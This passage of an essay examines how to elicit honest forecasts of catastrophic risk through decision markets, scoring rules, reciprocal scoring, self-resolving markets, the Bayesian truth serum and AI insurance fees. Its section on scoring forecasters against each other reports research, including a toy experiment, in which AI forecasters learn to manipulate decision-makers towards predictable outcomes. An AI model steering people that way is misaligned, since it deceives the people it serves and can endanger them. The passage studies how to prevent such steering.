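Suppose each contract has a logarithmic market maker with b = 100. If she honestly lowers the solar price to 33 cents, the company chooses wind and refunds all bets on solar. She had nothing to correct in the wind market, so she earns nothing. But if she also pushes the wind price down from 40 cents to 30, the company chooses solar, which she knows is the worse investment. It refunds her misleading bet against wind, and she expects to make $23.10 from correcting the solar price.

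She does this even though she doesn't care which kind of power the company buys. She profits from correcting a mispriced option, but only if the company chooses that option.

A single expert who is paid for accuracy has a related incentive to misreport, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the expert reports honestly, the manager chooses the first project, and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.69 because an even chance is hard to forecast well. If the expert claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. In general, the payment favours options with predictable results, whether the result is success or disaster.

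Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats good and bad outcomes alike can guarantee that an expert who maximises his score will lead her to the best option.

Chen and colleagues argue that refunds cause problems for honest reporting. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker is certain not to take, their disagreement can't affect their payments. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't be honest for both.

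One solution is to pay more for better outcomes. A company could ask one expert to recommend an option and pay him a share of the resulting profit, or a bonus for a year without an accident. He would then recommend the option he thinks is best. But the company has to put a value on every outcome in advance, and it learns little about the options he didn't recommend.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if each has some chance of being chosen. They also show that this is enough, provided that the organiser divides each payment by the probability of the option it chose. If option a has probability R(a) and an honest report about it would earn an average of V(a) when tested, the trader expects

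R(a) × V(a)/R(a) = V(a)

from that option. The probability cancels, so she expects the same total as if the organiser had tested every option.

Suppose the energy company takes the option with the higher price 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. When it takes the lower-priced option, it multiplies every gain and loss by 100. If the trader honestly lowers the solar price, there is still a 1% chance that the company will choose solar, in which case she gains or loses $6,931. Her average profit from the correction is $23.10, whichever option has the higher price. Lying about wind doesn't increase that profit, and it loses her $2.26 on average.

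Under the same scheme, the chemical plant would replace the valves 99% of the time and leave them alone 1% of the time. If the engineer raises the price of the accident contract for the old valves from 0.2 cents to 2 cents, she could gain $23,026 or lose $182. She still expects to make only $2.82, and her chance of collecting the $23,026 is one in 5,000. A risk-averse engineer may well decline the trade.

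The managers have a better reason to decline, which is that a random draw could force them to leave valves they believed were dangerous in service. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the old valves add $18 million to the plant's expected losses for the year, so even a 1% chance of leaving them costs $180,000 on average. The managers could reduce the chance to one in a million, but would then have to multiply the payments by a million. And if traders expect the managers to ignore an unwelcome draw, they will also expect bets on that option to be refunded, so they will have no reason to bet honestly.

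Two proposals make the scheme a little easier to run, though both still require sometimes taking the bad option. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact probability that each option will be chosen, as long as they trust that every option has a chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the risk of a huge payout from the organiser to a third party.

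*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids the random draw by having everyone report at the same time, so that each person is unsure which option the combined reports will favour. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the draw. But there is no public price to trade against, and the method won't work if everyone can guess the decision, as they probably could if many people had seen the valves stick.

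All of these repairs are for traders who don't care which option is chosen. Lovén and colleagues point out that the random draw is not an available remedy when the reporter has a stake in the decision itself, as with an AI agent that gains from being allowed to act. An engineer who would lose her job if the plant closed is in a similar position.

### What people did in an experiment

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017), Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel tested whether real people take advantage of the refund. They used two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. The goal was for a computer to draw a black ball. Online workers, who knew exactly what was in each urn, traded contracts on the two draws. To take part, they had to pass a test on the rules, which about half of the candidates failed.

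In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone against a market maker, under one of four rules. The computer drew from both urns, from one picked at random, from the one with the higher price, or from one picked by a lottery that favoured the higher price. Under the last two rules, some starting prices made it profitable to lie, and some people did. At those starting prices, the errors in the two prices added up to almost 6 points more than when the computer drew from both urns.

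The effect on decisions was small. The worse urn finished with the higher price 21.8% of the time when the computer followed the price, compared with 17.4% when it drew from both. So the incentive to lie did not cause most of the errors. The lottery led to much worse decisions. Prices under it were no more honest, and the computer drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time.

This is good evidence that a badly chosen lottery can do more harm than the lying it is meant to prevent. It doesn't test Chen and colleagues' scheme, because Teschner and colleagues describe ordinary refunded contracts, not payments scaled by the inverse of the probability.

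In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it, since either trader can profit by undoing the other's lie. The conclusion seems plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The estimated effect on pricing errors was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could have been as large as the 6 points found with lone traders. The traders also earned only about $2.50 each, which gave them little reason to look for a clever strategy.

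### When a conditional price misleads about causes

Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price may not show what an action would achieve. Suppose the valves are equally likely to be worn or sound, and the traders don't know which. These are the risks of an accident:

| Valves | If left alone | If replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | 4% | 1% |
| Sound | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Replacement lowers the risk in both cases. But suppose the managers will inspect the valves and replace them only if they are worn. The contract that applies if they replace the valves should then cost 1 cent, and the one that applies if they don't should cost 0.2 cents. A reader could easily conclude from these prices, wrongly, that new valves make the plant five times as dangerous.

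The prices are correct conditional probabilities, such as the probability of an accident given that we learn that the managers replaced the valves. But the managers need to know what would happen if they replaced them. A 2015 forum post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example in which the fate of North Korea's leader affects both who wins an American election and whether the country suffers a nuclear attack. The market then links the winner to the attack even though neither causes the other.

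Basing the decision on prices doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on two coins, in which the organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which kind it is before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and they will make money. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and they will get their money back.

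A Manifold user ran this market and announced that he would reveal the nature of coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%. The same article calls the set-up artificial because real decisions rarely come with a scheduled revelation, but safety decisions often do. For example, a plant might open a market in March, inspect its valves in May and decide in June.

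In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased when traders set them before the decision-maker receives new information. He thinks organisers can avoid this by announcing a decision just before they make it and by allowing trades from people who have the decision-maker's information. If the date is uncertain, they can hold a new market at each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* adds limited randomisation. The organiser rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to make the decision. Prices that apply only in that case show each option's effects, but the organiser must accept a random decision one time in 36.

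Hanson's remedies would work for the plant if the managers held the market after the inspection and let the inspectors trade. But by then the managers would already know about the valves, so they would learn less from the market. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, looks for similar conditions before it treats a conditional forecast as causal. A specific person must be making the decision and must supply the context, and the decision must be soon and hard to reverse. The company says it has no fully general solution.

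### Paying one forecaster who can change the outcome

The stable price of 1.05 cents in the earlier example is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as the standard of honesty for forecasts that influence events. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point.

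If an insurer in that example pays the engineer by the Brier score, her best report is 2%, because she knows it will make the managers replace the valves and cut the risk to 0.2%. She exaggerates because a safe plant is easier to forecast than one that may or may not get new valves.

Even slight influence can distort reports of rare events. Under the Brier score, when the best report is not at an extreme, the gap between it and the resulting belief is

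|r − f(r)| = |f′(r)| × |r − ½|

where f(r) is the probability of the event after a report of r. The gap is largest for reports far from 50%. Suppose the risk starts at 2% and each point she reports lowers it by only a tenth of a point. Her best report is then 5.8%, although she believes the risk will be 1.4%. Under the logarithmic score, she would report 2.7% and believe 1.7%.

Here the exaggeration makes the plant safer, but the same incentive can do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank, and depositors who read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Given the reaction they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under the Brier score, however, a report of 100% has the highest expected score. It raises the real probability of a run to 94.6%, and its expected score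 is 0.946, compared with 0.91 for an honest forecast of 10%.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a payer can make the error as small as she likes if she knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But she needs a scoring rule with very uneven stakes, which might pay millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds and a few cents at probabilities near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as no accident, a minor one and a serious one, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

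Markets do better at getting close to a fixed point, a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, if each trader is a small part of the market. Such a trader takes the price's influence on the outcome as given and bets on what will happen. The fixed point could still be the 90% forecast of a bank run, and the result doesn't cover an engineer who moves the price by herself.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

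Much of this recent work is about AI systems that would only make forecasts, which some researchers consider safer than systems that act for themselves. A system trained to forecast accurately might still learn to steer people towards predictable outcomes. These could include death, since dead people are much more predictable than living ones (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters about every option and pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker considers the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option whose forecast is best. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains from it.

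Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a one-third chance of making a profit and wind has a 40% chance. If both claim that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and neither forecaster earns anything. Either could do better by telling the truth about wind, because the company would then choose wind and the honest forecaster would expect to beat the other by 0.16 under the Brier score.

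Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option she would have chosen if she had known the truth, and all forecasts about that option are honest. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other options, but they do not always have a reason to be honest about them. The decision-maker can give them one by choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable, which never requires her to risk a catastrophic option. The descriptions of the options must also be detailed, because a forecaster could still influence anything left unspecified.

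In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained small models to make forecasts that influenced a simulated decision-maker. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker, and their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate. When models were trained against each other, their forecasts kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results. Training models against each other also removed much of the steering from those that had already learned it.

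The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This may be roughly true of two copies of one AI model, but it is not true of the staff at the plant. If the engineer reports a 2% risk from the old valves and a colleague who has never seen them sincerely reports 0.2%, a decision-maker who follows the most favourable forecast will use the colleague's figure. Averaging the two would give 1.1%, still only about half the engineer's estimate.

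## Catastrophes that cannot be settled or paid out

Hudson's forecasters collect their money after the outcome is known, as almost every trader so far has done. The central argument's seventh premise was that someone will observe the event and pay the winners. An accident at one plant leaves the exchange and the dollar intact, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill the trader, ruin the exchange or make money worthless. A trader who expects one of these results has little reason to buy a contract on the disaster, however likely she thinks it is.

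### Why the price can sit near zero

Let p be the probability of the event, s the chance that a $1 contract pays if the event happens, and m the value of a dollar at that point compared with a dollar now. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth

p·s·m

dollars to a buyer. For the plant, s and m are both close to 1, so a 2% risk makes the contract worth about 2 cents. Now take a nuclear war after which the exchange has a 5% chance of paying, in dollars worth a tenth as much to the buyer as today's. If the chance of war is 2%, the contract is worth a hundredth of a cent. If war is certain, it is worth half a cent. On an exchange that trades in whole cents, nobody would bid for it in either case.

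For human extinction, s is zero, so the contract is worth nothing to a buyer, however high the risk. Sellers' prices don't depend on the risk either. A seller loses his deposit if the world ends, but he would have lost his bank balance too, so he compares the contract with a bank account only for the case in which the world survives. If the bank pays 3% interest and the deposit earns none, he sells at any price above 2.9 cents, whether he thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two.

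Scoring rules fail in a similar way. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the chance that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so the forecaster cares only about her score if the firm survives, and her best report is zero. More generally, if the payment keeps a fraction w of its value after the event (w is s times m), her best report under any strictly proper rule is

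p·w / (p·w + 1 − p).

Suppose the engineer thinks her insurer would have only a 10% chance of being able to pay her after an accident. She believes the risk of an accident is 2%, but her best report is then 0.2%, the same as the official figure. An insurer who knew the chance of payment, w, could calculate her belief from her report. But if w is zero, her best report is 0% whatever she believes, unless she is certain there will be an accident.

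Hanson has suggested trading something that would keep its value in a disaster, such as tickets to a refuge. The price of a ticket would rise with the chance of needing it, but would also depend on how well the refuge works and whether the people inside would honour the tickets. Tickets would be worthless in an extinction, because every refuge would have failed.

### Money now, repaid if the world survives

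Someone who expects the end of the world can still spend money before it happens. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the use of the $100 without having to repay it.

Suppose a borrower receives L dollars now and owes R if the world survives. If he values each dollar of that repayment at d dollars today, he gains when L is greater than (1 − p)·d·R, so he breaks even at

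p = 1 − L/(d·R).

If he doesn't discount the future, d is 1 and the break-even probability for this bet is 50%. Over the loan's roughly 13 years, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the break-even to about 27%, and a rate of 5% lowers it to about 6%. At 6% he should accept the money even if he thinks there is no danger, because repaying double after 13 years amounts to only about 5.5% annual interest. So an onlooker can infer very little about p from his acceptance unless she also knows how impatient he is and what a bank would charge him.

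We can infer even less about the lender's beliefs. If Caplan's $100 would otherwise have stayed in his savings, the end of the world would have destroyed it anyway. He therefore gains from the bet whenever the repayment is more than the $100 would have grown to in savings, whatever probability he gives to disaster.

The lender also has to worry about default. Leaving interest aside, a lender who asks for $125 in return for $100 might think there is a 20% chance that the world will end, or a 20% chance that the borrower won't pay. The two are hard to separate, because a borrower who sincerely expects the end has reason to spend the money he would need to repay the loan. Making him set that money aside would secure the debt but defeat the purpose of the loan. He could pledge his house and go on living in it, but few people would mortgage a house just to show how likely they think a catastrophe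 is.

The loan is far too imprecise to measure beliefs about tail risks. A borrower who discounts at 3% and believes there is a 2% chance of disaster this year would promise to repay up to $105.10 in a year for $100 now. If she believed the chance was 0.2%, she would promise up to $103.21. A lender's doubts about whether she would repay would easily outweigh that difference.

### Near misses and other precursors

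Another approach is to trade contracts on smaller events that people survive and that happen often enough to test forecasts. These could be conventional clashes between nuclear powers, for nuclear war, or accidental releases of pathogens from laboratories, for a pandemic. Traders would be paid in ordinary money, and those who habitually underestimate danger would lose money before any catastrophe.

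The price of a contract on near misses gives only one of the two numbers needed to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. That risk is roughly the number of near misses expected in a year multiplied by the chance that one of them gets out of control. If a plant has ten valve failures a year and one in 500 causes a serious accident, the annual risk is about 2%. If one in 5,000 does, the risk is about 0.2%. An engineer and her managers could therefore agree on the ten failures and still disagree by a factor of ten about the danger. A market on valve failures would help only if they disagreed about how often the valves fail. Someone also has to define and record near misses, and trading on them gives the plant a new reason not to record them.

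If a technology has never caused a disaster, people may not agree on what the warning signs are. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. An exchange could list contracts on questions like these and pay the winners decades before 2100. The price would show how likely a warning sign was, but readers would still have to judge how much that sign changed the chance of a catastrophe.

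A method called choice-matching tries to tie answers about the distant future more closely to near-term forecasts. Each person answers an uncheckable multiple-choice question about the distant future and also forecasts a near-term event. Her pay depends partly on the score of her own forecast and partly on the average score of everyone who chose the same answer to the first question. In Lehmann's illustration, the first question is how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and the second is whether a company will reach a fusion milestone in 2030. A sceptic about fusion expects other sceptics to make the best forecasts about 2030, so she gives her real answer about 2100 to be grouped with them.

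This works only if people believe the two answers are positively related. A study in Warsaw tried to pair what residents would pay for solar panels with what they would spend on planting trees. Only 54% of those surveyed thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought the opposite. Disasters could easily produce the same disagreement, because some people will think a near miss makes a catastrophe more likely, and others will think it makes one less likely by frightening everyone into taking precautions.

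### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters without waiting for the event. The organiser divides them into separate groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to another group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle, including questions about the distant future and the effects of policies that governments never adopt.

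They illustrate both the idea and its main weakness with three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The forecasters can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize if they all give the same answer. Each answer is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by departing from it alone. But if everybody knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer, the only equilibrium is 500 million.

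Karger and colleagues also give a more formal model, in which a forecaster loses money or satisfaction as her forecast moves away from the truth and from the average of the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she expects others to say. In the model, forecasters have no opinion before they start their research, so her own findings are her best guide to what others will say. The two numbers are therefore the same, and she reports her findings honestly.

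At the plant, everybody starts from the official 0.2%. If the engineer expects the other group to rely on that figure and cares only about the prize, she should report 0.2% too. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem with private information and propose large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding out about the valves, the chance that at least one of them will is 99.5%. That person would still have to persuade most of the team, because the score uses the team's median. If only three people have ever inspected the valves, a 10% chance for each stranger is far too high.

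Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding careless responses. The participants forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes. They offered a second group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A third group entered a random draw for the same prizes.

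People paid on the panel's forecasts did almost as well as those paid on outcomes. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, their median was −0.52, compared with −0.53 for those paid on outcomes and −0.34 for those in the random draw. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, those paid on outcomes did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51). The two paid groups spent a similar amount of time on the task.

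This is good evidence that predicting a respected panel's answers can motivate people to do honest work. But Lehmann points out that the participants predicted experts rather than one another, and probably assumed the experts would be close to the truth. Two groups of equals might have been more tempted to settle for an easy answer. None of the ten questions was about a rare disaster. However, Lehmann cites a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which a related method, scoring people against a combination of everyone's forecasts, improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

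### The tournament on human extinction

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all. The Forecasting Research Institute used it from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

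For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, their scores depended on those predictions. The scoring therefore rewarded people for knowing what others believed, and gave them no direct reward for stating their own beliefs accurately. These are the median forecasts for AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors:

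| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Even after months of discussion, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. If people with that skill also tend to forecast the distant future more accurately, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

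There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know their friends' opinions. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts also included only five people.

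Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews 38 of them, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relationship with how worried forecasters were about the risks by 2100, so the results don't show which group's extinction forecasts to believe.

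One of the four tests shows what can go wrong with reciprocal scoring. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. A forecaster who was sure it would happen would have scored best by predicting those low figures. In the original version, where each person makes only one forecast, the organiser would never have learned that she disagreed.

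### Markets settled by a later trader

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a sequence of traders. They arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and move the price. After each trade, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the outcome, so if she says 2%, each "yes" contract pays 2 cents.

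The payment is the logarithmic market scoring rule with this one change. A trader who moves the price from q₀ to q, when the final forecast is r, receives

b·[r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

When b is $100, raising the price from 0.2% to 2% earns the engineer $2.82 if the last trader also says 2%, and loses her $1.36 if the last trader goes back to 0.2%. The $2.82 equals her expected profit from an ordinary contract, but she can collect it without waiting for an accident or the end of the year.

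A trader who is paid to agree with a later trader is tempted to influence her. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so a trader might exaggerate to make the last trader more certain. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by ensuring that the last trader has seen plenty of other evidence. They score a trader only if at least k others have followed her, and pay the final k a flat fee. The maximum distortion shrinks exponentially as k grows. To have about 50 scored traders when k is 50, the organiser would close the market with a 1% chance after each trade, and each trader would have about a 60% chance of being scored.

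Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest trading is an equilibrium when k is large enough. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and are indifferent to risk. Their observations must also be independent given the outcome, as in the earlier case of customers who buy from the same batch, and every new trader must bring at least a minimum amount of information. If only the engineer has seen the valves, the next 50 people have no new information to add, and a final trader who doubts her account will probably go back to the official figure.

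The design has one clear advantage over schemes that pay people simply for matching each other's reports. It pays them for improving on the standing price, so they earn nothing if they all repeat it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and Lehmann's review describes two on simpler self-resolving markets, in which contracts paid the closing price. In one, online participants watched draws from an urn and traded on the share of black balls. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but so many participants failed a comprehension test that they may not have noticed the difference. In the other, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

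### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Apart from a separate score for the prediction, a person who gives an answer receives

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

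where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose an insurer asks 100 engineers whether the risk at a typical plant is above 1%. If 30% say yes when people had predicted 15%, each "yes" earns ln 2, or 0.69. If 70% say no when people had predicted 85%, each "no" earns −0.19.

Honest answers can earn more because people use their own experience to estimate other people's. An engineer who has seen valves stick will suspect that many others have too, and that engineers who haven't will underestimate how many have. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and does best by saying it. Prelec's method guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium in a large group with the same starting beliefs, so each person does best by being honest if the others are. There are also dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well. The method accepts only answers from a fixed list, so the insurer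 would have to divide probabilities into ranges.

Most studies of the truth serum have not really tested it, because researchers usually told participants that honest answers would earn the most without explaining how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it usually works. In one experiment, people offered 77% of their earnings to charity when the question was hypothetical and 44% when the money was real. With a promise that honesty would earn the most, the hypothetical offer fell to 47%. But the promise might be false, since nobody can guarantee that the other participants are honest, and people who find out may stop believing it.

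The scores can look absurd. In a survey of energy experts, those who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, got high scores, while those who predicted a rise between those ranges got negative scores.

Peer prediction, a related family of methods, pays people according to how their reports compare with those of others who saw similar evidence. *Eliciting and Aggregating Truthful and Noisy Information* (Gao, 2014) describes an experiment in which online players repeatedly received a private signal and reported it. Under peer prediction, they learned to coordinate on answers unrelated to their signals, even when some of the uninformative equilibria paid less than honesty or had been removed by design. When the researchers removed peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

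The incentive payments therefore made the reports worse, but the game's many rounds made it unusually easy for players to coordinate on a common answer, and those paid a flat fee had no reason to lie. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe takes work, which people may not do for a flat fee. In a later experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants could do extra tasks to learn more before answering. Those who bet on one another's answers did more of these tasks than people with no incentive, but fewer than people who bet on the real outcome. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for policy.

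### Fees for AI developers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes basing very large payments on one of these methods. If an AI system caused a disaster worse than its developer could pay for, suing the developer afterwards would achieve little. Trout would instead make developers of the largest models pay the government a fee before each training run, and the government would promise to cover losses. The fee would depend on the risk, so developers could reduce it by making their systems safer. The government couldn't cover the losses from extinction, but the fee would still act as a tax on risk.

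American nuclear plants used to pay fees for a similar government guarantee. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not lower them. Trout would have a government agency estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, so that fees reflect risk. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, and a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum would reward honest answers.

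Developers would like the survey to produce low numbers. Like other interested reporters, they have a reason to shade their estimates, but with much more money at stake. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the fee is that cost times the average estimate of 100 people. A developer who says 0.2% instead of 2% lowers the average by 0.018 percentage points, which saves the developer $180 million.

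Trout suggests several ways to discourage developers from understating risk. The government could increase the survey rewards until they outweighed the savings from a lower fee, which in this example would mean putting at least $180 million at stake on one reply. It could also leave out a developer's own estimates when it calculates that developer's fee. Developers would then do best as a group by all giving low estimates, but each could raise its competitors' fees by giving higher ones. This removes the reason to understate, but it also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks. Most of those surveyed would be independent experts, so it would be reasonable to expect the majority to be honest. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban developers from polling the experts just before the survey.

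The last answer conflicts with the purpose of the survey. Trout wants the survey to reveal what developers privately know, without making them disclose technical secrets. But the truth serum pays for answers that are surprisingly common. If only a few people at one company have seen a dangerous test result, and the independent experts outnumber them 20 to 1, their alarming answer will probably be rare and earn them nothing.

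Trout's proposal competes with one by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who would have courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. As with a contract on near misses, the link between the small harm and the large one is unknown, and courts would have to estimate it. Trout expects their estimates to vary widely and thinks developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

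By the end of 2025 Trout was working for an AI insurer and had turned to studying private insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm, given that insured people have less reason to be careful. Insurers can counter this by inspecting policyholders, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. But some have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that affect outsiders, because a company's customers do little to punish it for those.

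Trout recommends a law that would require the leading AI companies to carry insurance, but only against catastrophes. Ideally, the companies would jointly own a single specialised insurer, and none could meet the requirement with an insurer of its own. Because each company would then help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to watch the others. Unlike people answering a survey, this insurer would lose money if it underestimated a risk and the accident happened. But an insurer with $20 billion would lose all of it whether the disaster cost a trillion dollars or killed everyone, so its premiums would not have to reflect the difference.
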